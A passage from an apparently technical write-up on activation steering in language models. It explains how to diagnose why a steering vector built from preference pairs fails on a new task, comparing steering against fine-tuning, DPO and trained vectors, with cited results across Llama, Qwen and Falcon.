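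Reweighting the scores can't fix this if the model never generates the missing response. Luo and colleagues fitted mixtures of reward heads to individual users, and these mixtures have the same limitation when they rank responses from a model with a narrower range of behavior.

### What has failed when a vector doesn't work?

A direction may fail on a new task because the preference pairs don't contain the preference in a form that applies there. The pairs may also be good but the vector a poor summary of them. Or even the best-chosen fixed shift in activations may be unable to produce the behaviour. A researcher can often tell these causes apart by changing one part at a time.

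When a vector fails on a new task, training the model on the same pairs can test whether the data is at fault. If the trained model also fails, the pairs are the likely problem, provided the training was adequate. The training probably wasn't adequate in La Cava and Tagarelli's comparison. Another test is to compute a new vector from text like that in the new task. If a vector computed from summaries made Subbiah and colleagues' models use headings in summaries, the short questions would have been the wrong source for the original vector.

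If training on the pairs works but steering doesn't, the researcher can train a vector on the model's output, as BiPO and RePS do. If the trained vector works where the averaged one failed, averaging was the problem. If a vector trained on the new task also fails but a plain instruction succeeds, the model has the ability, but adding a fixed vector doesn't bring it out. Rhyme may be such a case, because each line needs a different ending. The losses from combining vectors also suggest a problem with the steering method, at least when the vectors worked well alone.

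In Nie and colleagues' results for achievement, fine-tuning on ratings moved the moral judgements the right way in all three models, by 13.7 to 39.6, so the original statements contained something useful. Steering moved them the wrong way in all three models, whichever part of the layer supplied the vector. DPO, which used the same contrast pairs, also moved them the wrong way in Llama and Qwen, which makes the opposing statements that the language model wrote a plausible cause. But DPO scored +4.5 in Falcon, where steering scored −2.0 and −9.1, so bad pairs can't fully explain steering's failure in that model.
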